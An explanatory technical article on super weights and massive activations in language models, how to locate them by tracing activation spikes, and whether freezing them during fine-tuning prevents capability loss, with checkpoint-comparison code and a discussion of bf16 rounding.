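# How Fine-Tuning Changes a Language Model's Most Influential Weights, and Whether Protecting Them Prevents Capability Loss

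## Influential weights, activation outliers and capability loss

An influential weight in a language model is one whose removal, or even a small change to it, alters the model's behaviour far more than the same treatment of a typical weight would. In several widely used open models, setting a single weight out of billions to zero leaves the model unable to produce readable text. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights to adapt it to a new task or subject. Anyone who fine-tunes one of these models therefore has to decide whether to let training change the few weights the model depends on or to hold them fixed.

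Freezing the most influential weights during fine-tuning looks like an easy precaution, and researchers are still developing methods based on related ideas. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes LaLoRA, which penalises changes to weights with high curvature. Curvature is the second derivative of the loss (a measure of the model's error) with respect to a weight, or how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weight changes. Whether such a penalty, or freezing the weights entirely, preserves anything the user cares about is a separate question.

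### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Most of the activations that matter here are in the hidden state, a table with one row for each token and one column, called a channel, for each feature.

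A transformer, the standard design for these models, is a stack of layers that repeatedly add to this table. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as h(new) = h(old) + F(h(old)), where F stands for everything a layer computes. The running sum is the residual stream, and the direct path that carries the old value forward is a skip connection. With normalisation steps left out, one layer looks like this:

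```
residual stream h
   |
   |--> attention block ---------------------------> add result to h
   |
   |--> MLP block:  up and gate projections  --> x
   |                down-projection W, y = Wx -----> add y to h
   |
updated h goes to the next layer
```

The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Two of its matrices, the up and gate projections, expand the hidden state into a wider intermediate vector x, and a third, the down-projection, maps x back to the width of the residual stream. In OLMo-1B, a small open model with 16 layers, each layer's down-projection has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The weight in row r and column c multiplies intermediate channel c and adds the product to channel r of the residual stream. An unusually large product in an early layer can affect every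 later layer, because the skip connections pass it on until some layer cancels it.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a perplexity of 13.09 for OLMo-1B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

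### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the optimizer

Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the model change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrices fixed and learns a matrix to add to them. Where the original model has a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W + (α/r)BA

in which B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the constant α sets the scale of the addition. The rank r is small. For one attention matrix of OLMo-1B, with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means that training adjusts 32,768 numbers in B and A, against roughly 4.2 million in W. Their product still has an entry at every position of the matrix, so LoRA can alter the effective value of any weight in the matrices that it covers. It alters none in the matrices that it does not cover. In the main LoRA runs by Subramanian and colleagues it covered four attention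 matrices in each layer and left every down-projection exactly as it was.

Both kinds of fine-tuning use gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each trainable weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of training examples.

Most fine-tuning runs use some variant of the Adam optimizer, which keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. To compute a weight's step, Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second. Influential weights can have exceptionally large gradients, but because of this division they take steps of about the same size as weights with small gradients.

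### From outlier features to super weights

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) discovered activation outliers while trying to compress large models to run with 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, they report that a few channels of the hidden state hold values up to 20 times larger than those in other channels. A model with 6.7 billion weights had about 150,000 such outliers per input sequence, all in six channels. Zeroing those channels raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing as many random features raised it by about 0.1%. Sun and colleagues (2024) found a rarer kind of outlier in Meta's LLaMA2-7B, where at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state were extremely large, the largest about 2,000 against a median of 0.2. These values barely varied with the input, and replacing them with their averages didn't hurt the model's performance, so the researchers interpret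 them as fixed bias terms. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced such an activation in Llama-7B to a single weight in an early down-projection, which produces it by multiplying an already large input. Zeroing that weight reduces the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing.

These papers use easily confused names for different phenomena. An outlier dimension is a whole channel of the hidden state whose values or variance are far larger than those of other channels. Dettmers and colleagues, who called it an "outlier feature", required a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. A massive activation is a very large value in a fixed channel, carried through most layers but present at very few tokens. Sun and colleagues used loose thresholds of 100 in magnitude and around 1,000 times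 the median. They applied both definitions to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions respectively, none of which held massive activations. A finding about outlier dimensions therefore may not apply to massive activations, even within one model.

A super weight is a single number in an MLP down-projection whose zeroing destroys the model's ability to produce text, and the massive activation it creates is called a super activation. The published locations of super weights and massive activations match fairly well. Sun and colleagues found the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B in channels 1415 and 2533, and those of LLaMA2-13B in channels 2100 and 4743. The super weights that Yu and colleagues list for these models write into channels 2533 and 4743, but none writes into 1415 or 2100. How a few weights gain such influence during the original training is still unexplained,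 and Apple, where most of the super-weight team worked, names it as a subject for further research.

Freezing a super weight during training keeps its stored value fixed, but it does not fix the super activation, which depends on everything the model computes before it and may still change when training updates other weights.

### What counts as capability loss

Capability loss is the decline of something a model could do before fine-tuning and does less well afterwards. The older literature on neural networks calls it catastrophic forgetting, which suggests that facts are erased. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue for a wider definition that includes any systematic drift from the original model that harms its capabilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. The wider definition matters because standard tests can miss a loss. For example,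 after training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 0.7% on a test of instruction-following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

Retention is how much of its earlier performance a model keeps on tasks it was not fine-tuned for. An average score measures retention poorly, because a model that loses twenty correct answers and gains twenty others shows no change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) instead measure forgetting as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. On multiple-choice tests, they subtract the share of correct-to-incorrect changes expected from guessing. With k options, that share is (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after), assuming that a model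 that doesn't know the answer guesses uniformly and independently each time. For example, if accuracy on a four-option test falls from 70% to 60%, guessing is expected to account for such changes on 4% of the questions.

By this measure, forgetting was low to moderate in many current training pipelines, with larger losses in areas such as culture. Even a genuine flip may not mean that the model has lost the fact. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that respond to a question about a US president with an answer followed by code that often contains the answer. A few worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem, so the lower score is weak evidence that training damaged whatever weights hold the fact.

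Safety behaviour needs separate treatment because refusing harmful requests is a default behaviour that developers train into chat models, rather than a skill like arithmetic or translation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal can weaken even when the fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against this, reports that LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in two models, though less than training on harmful data did.

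A single fine-tuning run can also affect skills and refusal differently. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that refusal could collapse after a little harmless fine-tuning, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They suggest that the model keeps its internal representation of a harmful request but loses the connection from that representation to a refusal. If they are right, a method that perfectly preserves general knowledge might do nothing to preserve refusal. In contrast, Thede and colleagues observed that instruction fine-tuning made some Llama and Gemma models much more likely to refuse harmless but underspecified tasks.

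A protection method should therefore be scored separately on general skills and safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for evaluating the two together. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a small difference in safety between one protected run and one unprotected run could be noise.

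### Three questions about the same weight

Parameter-level protection is any rule that freezes chosen weights or penalises their change during fine-tuning. The case for it usually goes straight from an experiment in which zeroing weights has a dramatic effect to a recommendation to freeze them. Altering a weight and observing the output can show whether it is influential in the original model, but two questions remain. The first is whether a particular training run moves the weight, which can be checked by comparing its stored values before and after. The second is whether holding the weight still preserves anything, a causal question that only a further training run can settle.

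A law firm might fine-tune OLMo-1B on its contracts, using LoRA on only the attention matrices, and find that the model does worse on general questions. Yu and colleagues list two super weights for this model, both in an early down-projection. Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing both raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. But the firm's training doesn't change the down-projections, so both weights keep their original values, just as they would if the firm had deliberately protected them. The loss must therefore have another cause, perhaps the changed attention outputs, which alter the input to the down-projection.

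Now let the firm repeat the job with full fine-tuning, and suppose that each super weight moves by a tenth of a percent. The weights are influential and they have moved. It still does not follow that freezing them would have helped. Zeroing is a change of 100%, and the collapse that it causes does not establish what a change a thousand times smaller would do. More than a billion other weights were free to move in the same run, and any group of them might account for the loss. (The small size of the movement does not prove it harmless either, since a sufficiently sensitive weight could do damage at that scale.)

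To find out, the firm would have to fine-tune the model again with the two weights frozen and everything else the same, and compare retention. It would also need a random-mask control, a run that freezes the same number of weights chosen at random. Freezing many weights limits how much the model can learn, and a model that learns less may well forget less, whichever weights are frozen. The control separates this effect from any benefit of protecting the particular weights.

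Influential weights are not necessarily good ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. They call these super weights, although the set is far larger than the handful Yu and colleagues identified. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, fell to about 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights in OLMo-1B instead raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, although this control used a single random seed. This is a reason not to train the highest-ranked weights alone. It does not show whether freezing them helps, because the test measured performance on the new task rather than retention, and because ordinary fine-tuning changes many other weights at the same time.

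## Finding the weights a model depends on

Zeroing weights one at a time and checking the output would, in principle, find every influential weight in a model. At one second per test, however, testing the 6.7 billion weights of Llama-7B would take more than 200 years. Yu and colleagues instead look for the abnormally large activation that a super weight creates and trace it back to the weight. The search needs one prompt and no training data.

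### Tracing a spike back to a weight

The down-projection computes each of its outputs as a sum. For token i and output channel j,

Y(i, j) = Σ X(i, k) · W(j, k), summed over all intermediate channels k

where X holds the intermediate vectors, one row per token, and W is the down-projection matrix. Most outputs add up thousands of small terms. But if an input X(i, k) and the weight W(j, k) that multiplies it are both far larger than their neighbours, their product swamps the rest of the sum, and Y(i, j) is roughly X(i, k) · W(j, k). The channel of the large output then gives the weight's row, j, and the channel of the large input gives its column, k. This leads to a short procedure:

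1. Run one prompt through the model and record the input and output of every down-projection.
2. Find the largest absolute input and the largest absolute output in each layer, and plot both against the layer number.
3. Choose the layer where both plots spike. Read the row from the output spike and the column from the input spike.
4. Set the weight at that position to zero and run the prompt again.
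5. Repeat from step 2 until little is left of the large spikes.

In Llama-7B, both plots spike in layer 2, counting from zero. The largest input is in channel 7003 and the largest output is in channel 3968, so the super weight is in row 3968 and column 7003. Its address in the Hugging Face version of the model is `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`. One figure caption in the paper swaps the row and column, which must be an error because the matrix has only 4,096 rows, one for each channel of the hidden state.

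Repeating the search matters because many models have more than one super weight. Yu and colleagues found at most three in most of the models they examined, and six in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Their published positions, with layers counted from zero, are:

| Model | Row | Column | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 2070 | 7310 | 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 | 1, 2, 7, 24 (one per column) |
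| Phi-3-mini | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 | 2 |
| | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 2723 | 4 |
| Llama-7B | 3968 | 7003 | 2 |
| Llama2-7B | 2533 | 7890 | 1 |
| Llama-13B | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 | 2 |
| Llama2-13B | 4743 | 7678 | 3 |
| Llama-30B | 5633 | 12817 and 17439 | 3 |
| | 5633 | 14386 | 10 |

Super weights in the same model often share a row, which means that they write into the same channel of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues describe them as always sitting in an early layer, but one of the four in OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32, so a search that stops after the first few layers can miss some. The positions carry over from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, at least for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, so a user of the chat version can start from the base model's entry in the table. (The values stored there may still differ.)

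The choice of prompt can affect whether a massive activation appears. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that Mistral-7B produces no massive activation at the start of a text unless the text opens with the beginning-of-sequence token, which tokenizers usually add. Without this token, the massive activation appears at the first delimiter, such as a full stop. A short prompt with neither might produce no massive activation. When the text began with the token, every model family they tested produced massive activations.

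The same weights produce the largest spikes across many prompts, at least in OLMo-1B and on Wikipedia text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2 through the model and recorded which down-projection weights produced the largest spikes in each. Nine positions appeared in all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent appeared in 63%, and only 58 positions appeared at all. The set had settled after about 100 passages. But Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, while these nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12. A position can spike in every passage without the model depending on it, and the only way to check is to zero the weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two weights in this model, so they did not establish that it depends on all nine.

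### What zeroing one weight does

Yu and colleagues compared the original Llama-7B with three edited copies. In the first, they zeroed the super weight. In the second, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights. In the third, they zeroed the super weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
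|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 73.51% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 0.52% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 69.88% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 12.79% | 721 |

The average understates the collapse because most of the tests are multiple-choice, and even a broken model gets some answers right by chance. Accuracy fell almost to zero on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage and is unlikely to guess it by chance.

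Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. This comparison makes the result convincing, since the damage evidently comes from the super weight itself and not from a general fragility in the model.

Zeroing the super weight makes the model assign more probability to very common words and punctuation. Over 500 prompts, it roughly doubled the probability of "the", and multiplied that of a full stop by five and a comma by ten. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The edited model's top prediction was "the", with a probability of 9.0%.

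Restoring the massive activation tests whether the super weight matters only because it creates that activation. The researchers calculate that the repair recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains less than half of the effect. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the repaired model's reported score equals the original's to two decimal places, an unlikely coincidence for a model with a perplexity of 721. On the other five tests, the repair recovered about 31%. The recovery is probably incomplete because the super weight multiplies its input at every token, whereas the massive activation appears at very few. An intact massive activation in a fine-tuned model therefore does not guarantee that the super weight still has its full original effect.

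Zeroing a weight is also the harshest edit short of changing its sign. Yu and colleagues tried milder edits, multiplying the super weights of several models by factors between 0 and 3. In each model, some amplification improved average accuracy very slightly. The models therefore tolerate at least some increase in these weights.

Compression provides another test. Quantization saves memory by storing weights as lower-precision numbers, which shifts most of them slightly. In *Float8@2bits*, Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026) used the spike test to find the layers with super weights. When they left those layers out of their 8-bit integer compression of Llama2-7B, the model performed as well as they had expected. Leaving the layers out also improved results with two other compression methods. This is good evidence that the spike test finds something that matters in practice, but weaker evidence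 about single weights, because the researchers exempted whole layers and any of the millions of other weights in them might have contributed to the improvement.

### The rows that feed a super weight

A super weight produces a massive activation only because its input is already large, and other weights produce that input. To compute each intermediate channel k, the model multiplies the hidden state by row k of the gate projection and by row k of the up-projection, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the gate's result, and multiplies the two results together. Oh and colleagues feed the beginning-of-sequence token into the model, find the intermediate channels with the largest values in the layer where the massive activation arises, and call the corresponding rows of the two matrices massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, the top five channels correspond to 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, or about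 0.0005% of the model.

They then edited the gate and up projections of that one layer in two opposite ways. The zeroing edit set the top five rows of both matrices to zero. The retaining edit kept only those rows and zeroed all the others, which removed thousands of times more weights. Each cell below gives average perplexity on three text collections, followed by average accuracy on five tests.

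| Model | Original | Top five rows zeroed | Only top five rows retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22; 73.0% | 122.74; 39.4% | 20.95; 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43; 80.1% | 7,707; 38.9% | 6.89; 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (8-bit) | 3.61; 81.3% | 1,135; 38.1% | 5.81; 76.4% |

Zeroing five rows per matrix did far more harm than zeroing all the others, even in a model with 405 billion weights. The result is less clear-cut for Llama-3-70B, which lost about 21 points of accuracy when only those five rows were kept. Oh and colleagues report that the largest models need their top 30 rows to keep their performance, while Llama models of up to 13 billion weights nearly keep theirs with only the top row.

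Both edits change two matrices in a single early layer and leave every other layer intact. The retaining result therefore shows only that this layer's MLP block does little that the tests can detect apart from producing the large values. The experiment doesn't test how learning is distributed over the rest of the model, so it doesn't support their broader conclusion that pretraining concentrates learning on the massive weights.

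The row-level search and the spike test agree closely. Both teams studied Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, and in each model the top-ranked row of Oh and colleagues has the same index as a super weight's column. The indices are 7890, 7678, 7310 and 808, respectively. Oh and colleagues' layer numbers are higher by one because they count from one. The match makes sense because, in Llama2-7B for example, row 7890 of the gate and up projections computes the value that column 7890 of the down-projection multiplies. Freezing only the super weight in that model would leave the 8,192 weights in the two rows that compute its input trainable.

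### Why the largest weights are often the wrong ones

Sorting weights by absolute value requires no prompt. Subramanian and colleagues did this across seven kinds of weight matrix in every layer. The ranking looked plausible at first, because down-projections, where super weights are also found, contained 80% of the ten largest weights and 52% of the hundred largest.

Ranking weights by size can put them in the wrong order, because a weight's contribution also depends on the input it multiplies. For example, a weight of 1.2 with a typical input of 0.1 would add 0.12 to the residual stream, while a weight of 0.2 with an input of 500 would add 100.

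In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues published a zeroing experiment on ten models that shows how far the two methods can diverge. For five models they zeroed positions that they credit to Yu and colleagues, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, and in Phi-3-mini from 9.48 to 3,543. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B it grew beyond any finite value, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from about 80% to the chance level of 25%. (OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on that test, down from 73.3%, which is a reminder not to judge a collapse by multiple-choice accuracy alone.)

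They zeroed the two largest weights instead in the other five models, which were Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three Llama models (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). Perplexity stayed within 0.2% of its original value, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. The size of the weights can't explain the difference, because the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

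Subramanian and colleagues present this as evidence that the collapse does not occur in all language models. The experiment cannot show that, because they chose the second five models' weights by magnitude instead of running the spike test, and so may have zeroed the wrong ones. Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues' main example of a model with a super weight, would probably have been unharmed by the same test. Its super weight is not among its very largest weights, and removing 7,000 other large ones barely affected it. In an appendix, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the spike test may find critical positions that magnitude ranking misses. Their experiment does establish that high magnitude is not enough to make a weight influential.

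Other evidence helps with some of the five models. The three Llama models have close relatives that collapse. Llama-3-8B does so in both studies, and Llama-3.1-405B does so when Oh and colleagues zero its massive weights. It would be surprising if none of the three had the same dependence. In contrast, Oh and colleagues found that the Gemma-2 models lost almost nothing when they zeroed the top rows, or even when they removed the layer's gate and up projections altogether. The Gemma-2 models apply an extra normalisation step to the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which may stop any one weight from gaining so much influence. Gemma-2-9B-it may therefore well have no super weight, but the evidence for this comes from the row-level test, not the magnitude ranking.

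The same problem affects the experiments in which Subramanian and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked weights. In their methods, they say they chose the positions by magnitude ranking, but in their list of limitations they say they used the spike test. The published spike-test positions are too few to fill even their smallest set, so nearly all of the trained weights must have come from the ranking. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence about large weights as a group than about super weights in the strict sense.

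### Scoring a weight together with its input

A simple repair is to multiply each weight by the size of what feeds it. Wanda, a pruning method that Mingjie Sun and others published in 2024, scores the weight in row j and column k as

score(j, k) = |W(j, k)| · ‖X(k)‖

where ‖X(k)‖ is the norm of input channel k: the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in some sample text. Pruning methods delete the weights with the lowest scores, but the top of the same list is a reasonable place to look for influential ones. In the example above, with a single token, the scores are 0.12 and 100, which puts the two weights in the right order.

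The score takes little compute because the model only has to process some text, without computing gradients. Fisher importance, which averages squared gradients, also needs a backward pass. Unlike the spike test, which finds super weights one at a time, the score ranks every weight in a matrix at once. This makes it useful for protecting a few thousand weights instead of two or three. A score of this type can also rank safety-related weights if it is computed on harmful requests and refusals instead of ordinary text.

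The score is less effective at finding super weights because a norm over many tokens dilutes a spike that occurs at only one. If a channel reaches 1,000 times the typical value at the first token of a 2,048-token text and behaves normally elsewhere, its norm is only about 22 times that of an ordinary channel. In a ten-token prompt, it would be about 316 times. A short text that opens with the beginning-of-sequence token therefore makes super weights stand out more in the ranking, but it gives a less accurate measure of the other weights. With either length, the score only predicts influence, so the top candidates still have to be zeroed to confirm it.

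### Which newer models still have them

Almost all published super-weight positions are from models released in 2023 and 2024. For newer models, massive activations are better documented than the weights behind them. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open checkpoints from eight model families, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on 5,000 texts. Twenty of the checkpoints had massive activations by Sun and colleagues' definition, which requires a magnitude above 100 and above 1,000 times the median.

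The count is best read as approximate, because the researchers' peak and median values for two of the 20 models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-2-2B, give ratios of only about 740 and 60. One of the four models that failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a peak of 7,968, but its other activations are also large, so its ratio is only about 570. The other three are Qwen3.5 models, which failed because their activations are small throughout. The 9-billion-weight version peaks at 956, and the smallest at 122. By comparison, the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 peaks at 696,320.

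Peak activations also don't follow a steady trend from one generation to the next. At similar model sizes, they rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while in Google's models they rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Larger models within a family usually have larger peaks, but a user can't infer from a model's size or release date whether it has massive activations.

A massive activation doesn't prove that a model has a super weight, either. All three Gemma-2 base models in the survey passed the test for massive activations, yet Oh and colleagues could remove two whole projection matrices in this family without a noticeable loss in performance. The way the activation grows may explain this. Chen and colleagues found that in models such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the peak jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high, much as in Llama. In the Gemma and Qwen3.5 models,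 it builds up gradually over many layers. A sudden jump points to one down-projection, where the spike test can find the weight responsible, but a gradual rise may not come from any single weight. Chen and colleagues didn't zero any weights, so their survey shows where a search for super weights is promising, but not what it would find.

The search is more complicated in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has several parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Oh and colleagues examined Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. In the second layer, where the massive activation arises, the router gave expert 4 a far higher probability than the others for the beginning-of-sequence token. An expert that carries a model's massive activation is called a super expert, and its down-projection is the one to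 search. Zeroing the top 50 rows in expert 4 alone considerably reduced Mixtral's accuracy but did not break the model completely. Running the spike test on a mixture-of-experts model requires recording each expert's input and output separately.

Newer mixture-of-experts models often have smaller peaks. Chen and colleagues compared two pairs of Qwen models of similar total size, in which only one model per pair has experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has experts, peaked at 1,512, while Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, 23.4 times as high. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the difference was 14-fold. The researchers caution that two pairs are a small sample and that Alibaba may also have trained the models differently. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception to the pattern, since it has experts but peaks at 43,008.

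The survey is also relevant to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the one model that the magnitude experiment left unresolved. Its base version fails the test for massive activations only because its ordinary activations are so large, and instruction tuning left its peak activation at exactly 7,968. This peak might come from a super weight that magnitude ranking missed, or from the combined effect of many weights. Running the spike test once and zeroing whatever it finds would settle the question.

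## Measuring how far fine-tuning moves them

Anyone with both the original and the fine-tuned model can subtract an influential weight's original value from its fine-tuned value to see whether training moved it. However, most released models store their weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record small changes, so a weight can appear unchanged even though the optimizer adjusted it at every step. A change of, for example, 1% is also hard to interpret without knowing how far ordinary weights moved in the same run.

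### Comparing two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The comparison needs one checkpoint from just before fine-tuning, one from after it, and the positions that the spike test found.

1. Confirm that the second checkpoint descends from the first.
2. Note the number format of each file, then convert both to 32-bit so that the subtraction adds no rounding of its own.
3. At each position, record the absolute change, |w₁ − w₀|, and the relative change, |w₁ − w₀| / |w₀|.
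4. Calculate the same figures for the other weights in the row. Record the median and the share of weights that did not change at all.
5. Run the spike test on both models with identical tokens, and compare the layer, channel, token and size of the massive activation.

For the super weight of Llama2-7B, steps 2 to 4 take a few lines of Python:

```python
w0 = base.model.layers[1].mlp.down_proj.weight[2533].detach().float()
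w1 = tuned.model.layers[1].mlp.down_proj.weight[2533].detach().float()
change = (w1 - w0).abs()

print(change[7890], change[7890] / w0[7890].abs())   # the super weight
print(change.median(), (w1 == w0).float().mean())    # its row
```

The main release of a base model isn't always the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured the cosine similarity between pairs of released checkpoints, which is close to 1 for a model and its light fine-tune and close to 0 for unrelated weights. The supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two did not start from the same random weights. Its similarity with a different checkpoint, published as a side branch, was 0.995. Subtracting the wrong base would have made it appear that fine-tuning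 moved the weights much further than it did. A summary of the whole matrix might not have exposed the mistake, because one common measure of how concentrated an update is gave almost the same result for the difference between the unrelated checkpoints as for the real update.

The row is a good comparison group because all its weights write into the same channel of the residual stream. If a super weight changes by 0.5% and the median weight in its row changes by 3%, training has changed the super weight proportionally less than is typical for the row. The median is a better summary than the mean because a weight very close to zero can double after a tiny step.

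The last step is to check the super weight's input, because the massive activation depends on both the weight and its input. If the weight falls by 2% and the input rises by 2%, the activation stays almost the same. The spike test records both the input and the output, so a user can tell whether the weight or the input changed.

Massive activations also vary slightly from text to text, which gives a scale for judging any difference between the two models. Over 100 texts, Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was only about 1.1% of the mean. Replacing the activations with their averages did no harm, so a shift within this range after fine-tuning is unlikely to matter much by itself.

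The original and fine-tuned models need to be compared on identical tokens because the beginning-of-sequence token can affect where massive activations appear. When Sun and colleagues added it to their texts, some of the massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B shifted onto it. A chat template, which wraps a prompt in extra tokens, could cause a similar shift that looks like an effect of fine-tuning.

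### What released models show

Instruction tuning usually leaves the outliers where they are, as Yu and colleagues found for the super weights of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in the chat versions of Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, and in Mistral-7B-Instruct, had largely the same sizes and locations as in the base models.

Mixtral-8x7B was an exception. In the base model, massive activations appeared at the first token, at delimiters such as the newline, and at a few words such as "and" and "of". After instruction tuning, they disappeared from the newline token. Sun and colleagues did not investigate why. They compared the models using plots from a few short example texts, which are enough to show that the outliers persist but not to measure a change of a few percent.

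Mixtral may also be an example of persistence through much heavier training. Mixtral and Mistral-7B both have massive activations in channel 2070, which is also the channel that Mistral-7B's super weight writes into. Sun and colleagues suggest that Mixtral may have started as a copy of Mistral-7B.

Other kinds of outlier also persist through fine-tuning. Rudman et al. (2023) reported this for outlier dimensions, and An et al. (2025) for systematic outliers, their term for unusually large values that recur at fixed places in a model's weights, activations and attention scores.

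The spike test can find a super weight in the same row and column of two models even if its value has grown by a tenth, so matching positions do not show that the value is unchanged. They also do not show that training avoided the weight, because a weight that starts out far more influential than its neighbours will probably still be the most influential after an ordinary amount of movement.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* covers eight configurations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Post-training changed every one of the 291 to 339 weight tensors in each model, but the changes were modest. The average cosine similarity between corresponding blocks of weights was above 0.99, and the size of the difference was less than 13% of the size of the original weights. A tensor counts as changed if even one of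 its millions of entries differs, so finding that every tensor changed doesn't show whether any particular super weight did.

The size of a change also does not reliably predict its effect. Altaf added random numbers to every attention and MLP matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, scaling them to match the overall size of the change made by its real post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real change, of the same size, produces the instruction-tuned model, which scores 64.5%. Comparing a super weight's movement with that of its row can therefore show that the weight moved unusually far, but not that the movement did damage.

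### How 16-bit rounding hides small changes

Released checkpoints usually store weights in bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values depends on their size. Near a weight w, it is

spacing = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If training adds less than half of this spacing to a stored weight, the sum rounds back to the old value and the update disappears.

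For a weight of 0.206, log₂|w| is about −2.28, which rounds down to −3. The spacing is therefore 2^(−10), or about 0.00098, and a step must exceed about 0.00049 to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.0035, the spacing is 2^(−16), or about 0.000015, so a step only has to exceed about 0.0000076. A step of 0.00001 therefore changes only the smaller weight, and rounding makes that weight move by the full 0.000015.

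The threshold is always between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight, highest just above a power of two and lowest just below the next one. Adam takes steps of roughly the same absolute size for all weights, so its steps clear the threshold much more easily for small weights than for large ones. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) calculates that, in one small robot-control model, a step of 0.00001 cannot change any weight above about 0.004. Such weights make up 88% of those trained by the default recipe.

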